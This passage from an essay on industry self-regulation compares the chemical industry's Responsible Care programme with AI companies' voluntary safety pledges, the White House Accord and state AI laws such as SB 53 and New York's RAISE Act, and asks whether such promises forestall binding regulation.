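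Such experiments measure what people say they want after learning about a programme. A real campaign lasts for years, and the industry's opponents can explain what is wrong with its promises. People may also change their minds again when a company breaks a promise. Malhotra and colleagues present their results as showing limits to the strategy as well as a source of corporate power.

### Responsible Care

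If modest promises reduce the demand for laws, it matters what the promises achieve. Some of the best evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry set up in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful firms suffered.

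The industry's trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but did not specify how much pollution a firm had to cut. Each firm set its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examined the programme about a decade after it began, when the association had still never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

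King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that federal law required factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and part of the industry.

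Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, members also improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their safest conclusion is that they found no sign that the programme helped its members improve faster.

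The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, a figure that a company could have truthfully quoted to defend Responsible Care. But improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it, which would have shielded members from criticism.

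In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt more carefully with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They followed 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its company to join, but would not directly change emissions at the company's plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant became cleaner after the company joined for that reason, the programme would be a likely cause.

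The first study found no reduction on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The usual yearly decline across all plants was 6%, so joining would have cancelled about a year's progress. The method assumes that plants owned by the same company don't share pollution-cutting technology, and it uses the number of employees as a rough substitute for output. But the second study, which used a different approach and four more years of data, also found no benefit.

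Neither study shows that Responsible Care prevented a law. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the programme began, and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set technology standards for nearly 190 hazardous air pollutants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research, based on the trade association's once-confidential documents, that concluded the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was its purpose, it did not prevent one of the most important rules, though nobody knows what else Congress might have passed without the programme.

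Self-regulation seems to have worked better in American nuclear power, where the industry's own institute inspected plants. The institute was backed by a federal regulator and twice gave it inspection findings. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each firm. They also noted that they could study chemical companies only because the law required those companies to publish their emissions. Such a study would have been almost impossible in many other industries.

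### The life of a pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into levels loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Models at more dangerous levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised that if its models became dangerous faster than it could build this protection, it would pause training or delay release until the protection was ready.

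Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a larger concession than most companies make, because it limited the company's main business. But Anthropic defined the policy's safety levels, judged which one a model had reached, and could change the policy with its board's approval. The first version also allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

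The policy did place a burden on Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter third level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Shortly before the release, however, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Outside researchers noticed the change because Anthropic publishes each version of the policy.

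In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause and kept a narrower one that applies only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic feared handing the lead to less careful developers. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strongest security requirements without government help. These are serious reasons, but the danger from rivals was just as foreseeable in 2023.

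The pledge was withdrawn after two years and five months. Advocates who had given up a binding rule in exchange for it would then have had neither the rule nor the pledge. One case doesn't show how often such pledges last, but it does show that advocates can't assume the next one will be permanent.

It is less clear whether the pledge weakened demand for a law in the meantime. California came closest to a strong one in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Anthropic at first asked for large changes. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and face legal consequences mainly if a disaster followed, rather than have a state agency enforce the rules beforehand. After the sponsor accepted some of its requests, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's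 benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

The governor objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings, and he did not cite companies' promises as his reason. This is only weak evidence against the idea that voluntary commitments head off binding rules, since governors don't list everything that influenced them. Anthropic's letters are stronger evidence of a different effect. They suggest that a company with its own safety policy will prefer a law built around such policies and can offer its own as an example.

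### The White House Accord

The clearest recent test of voluntary promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* sets out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats.
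2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the document names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator, and the reports go to its own board.

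The Accord is much like Responsible Care. In both, companies with a shared reputation to protect agreed to adopt certain procedures, without a common target or a regulator to punish those that fall short. The Accord does include outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked until 2002. That could be a real improvement, depending on the terms each company sets for them.

It also meets, or nearly meets, the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found voluntary programmes most persuasive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the leaders of every major American lab had made the commitment, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology.

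The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage of the Accord in which the signatories accept that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Campaigners can cite that passage, and can ask a company that has agreed to outside audits why it would object to a law requiring them.

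It would be hard to show that the Accord stopped a federal law, because Trump already opposed one. He had said the same day that the United States should not "stifle" AI, and in December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A law he would probably have vetoed was unlikely to pass with or without the Accord. If legislators who had sponsored AI bills before September drop them and cite the Accord as their reason, that would be good evidence of preemption. If they instead copy its four layers into a bill with penalties, the Accord will have contributed to binding legislation.

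### The laws that passed anyway

Several states have acted without waiting for Congress, which is the main evidence that voluntary promises do not prevent binding rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the most useful examples because both began as attempts to regulate the most capable models directly.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
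| Voluntary practice as template | Yes: published safety frameworks | Yes, largely by way of SB 53 |
| Companies' part | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked for other agreements to count as compliance | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed version. A super PAC backed by investors and OpenAI's president opposed its sponsor |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it, report serious incidents | Similar, with most incidents reported within 72 hours |
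| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 turns the voluntary practice of publishing a safety framework into a legal duty. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but the state doesn't decide what the framework must promise. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So if Anthropic had made its pause pledge in a framework under SB 53, it could still have dropped the pledge.

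In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as its voluntary policy. This arrangement is sensible for a company that wants to promise more than the law requires, but it also means that courts may be unable to enforce the company's most ambitious promises.

Even so, SB 53 lets critics allege a breach of law where they could previously have alleged only a broken promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. However, a $1 million fine would be less than a millionth of what Anthropic, for example, was worth when it listed.

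Both laws lost stronger provisions before becoming law. One version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. OpenAI had also suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This came close to asking the state to accept a voluntary commitment in place of its own law.

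In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any AI model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's SB 53. SB 53 had written voluntary frameworks into law, which gave New York a milder template to copy.

This is the best evidence of preemption in AI so far, and it concerns the content of the laws, since both states did legislate. The evidence is incomplete because companies also lobbied against the stricter versions, and a governor might want two large states to share one set of rules for practical reasons. Newsom's veto in 2024 also suggests that a ban on risky releases might have failed even if no company had published a safety framework. In that case, the frameworks made a modest law possible where there would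 have been none.

Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check companies' claims. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

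SB 813's original design offered companies a clear benefit for accepting outside checks, which might have brought in developers who would otherwise have refused them. But a lenient certifier could have weakened the threat of lawsuits, one of the few binding pressures that already existed. AB 1405's register of auditors involved no such trade. A register leaves companies' legal duties unchanged and makes it a little harder for an auditor with a bad record to find new clients.

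### A federal law that a company drafts

Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315, and every new state measure gives companies another reason to want a single federal law. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Drafting one is odd on a simple reading of the preemption model, in which firms make concessions to avoid a law.

One explanation is that Anthropic already does much of what the rules would require. Its federal proposal of July 2025 would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, protected employees who report wrongdoing, and made it illegal to lie about following the framework. Anthropic was already publishing such documents, so the proposal would have meant little extra work for it and more for its less careful rivals. It may also have sincerely wanted rivals to meet the same standard. Either motive could have led Anthropic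 to propose the same bill, so its motives can't be determined from the text alone.

Anthropic's conduct on state laws counts in its favour. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would have had good reason to stay quiet.

A federal bill could still weaken existing rules by overriding state law. This legal preemption may have the same result as preemption in the economists' sense, in which voluntary concessions head off stricter rules. If Congress made the duties in SB 53 national and forbade states to go further, developers in every state would have to publish frameworks, which would be a gain. But a state that later wanted to ban risky releases, as New York's legislature did in 2025, could not do so.

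Campaigners can judge a company's draft bill by comparing it with what the company already does. If the bill requires nothing more, the company is giving up only its freedom to stop, though Anthropic's pause pledge showed that this freedom has value. A duty the company does not yet meet, such as letting a public body choose its evaluators, would be stronger evidence that it is willing to accept legal constraints. If the bill would override state laws, campaigners also have to count the stricter rules that states might otherwise pass in the next few years, which are easy to overlook because nobody has written them yet.
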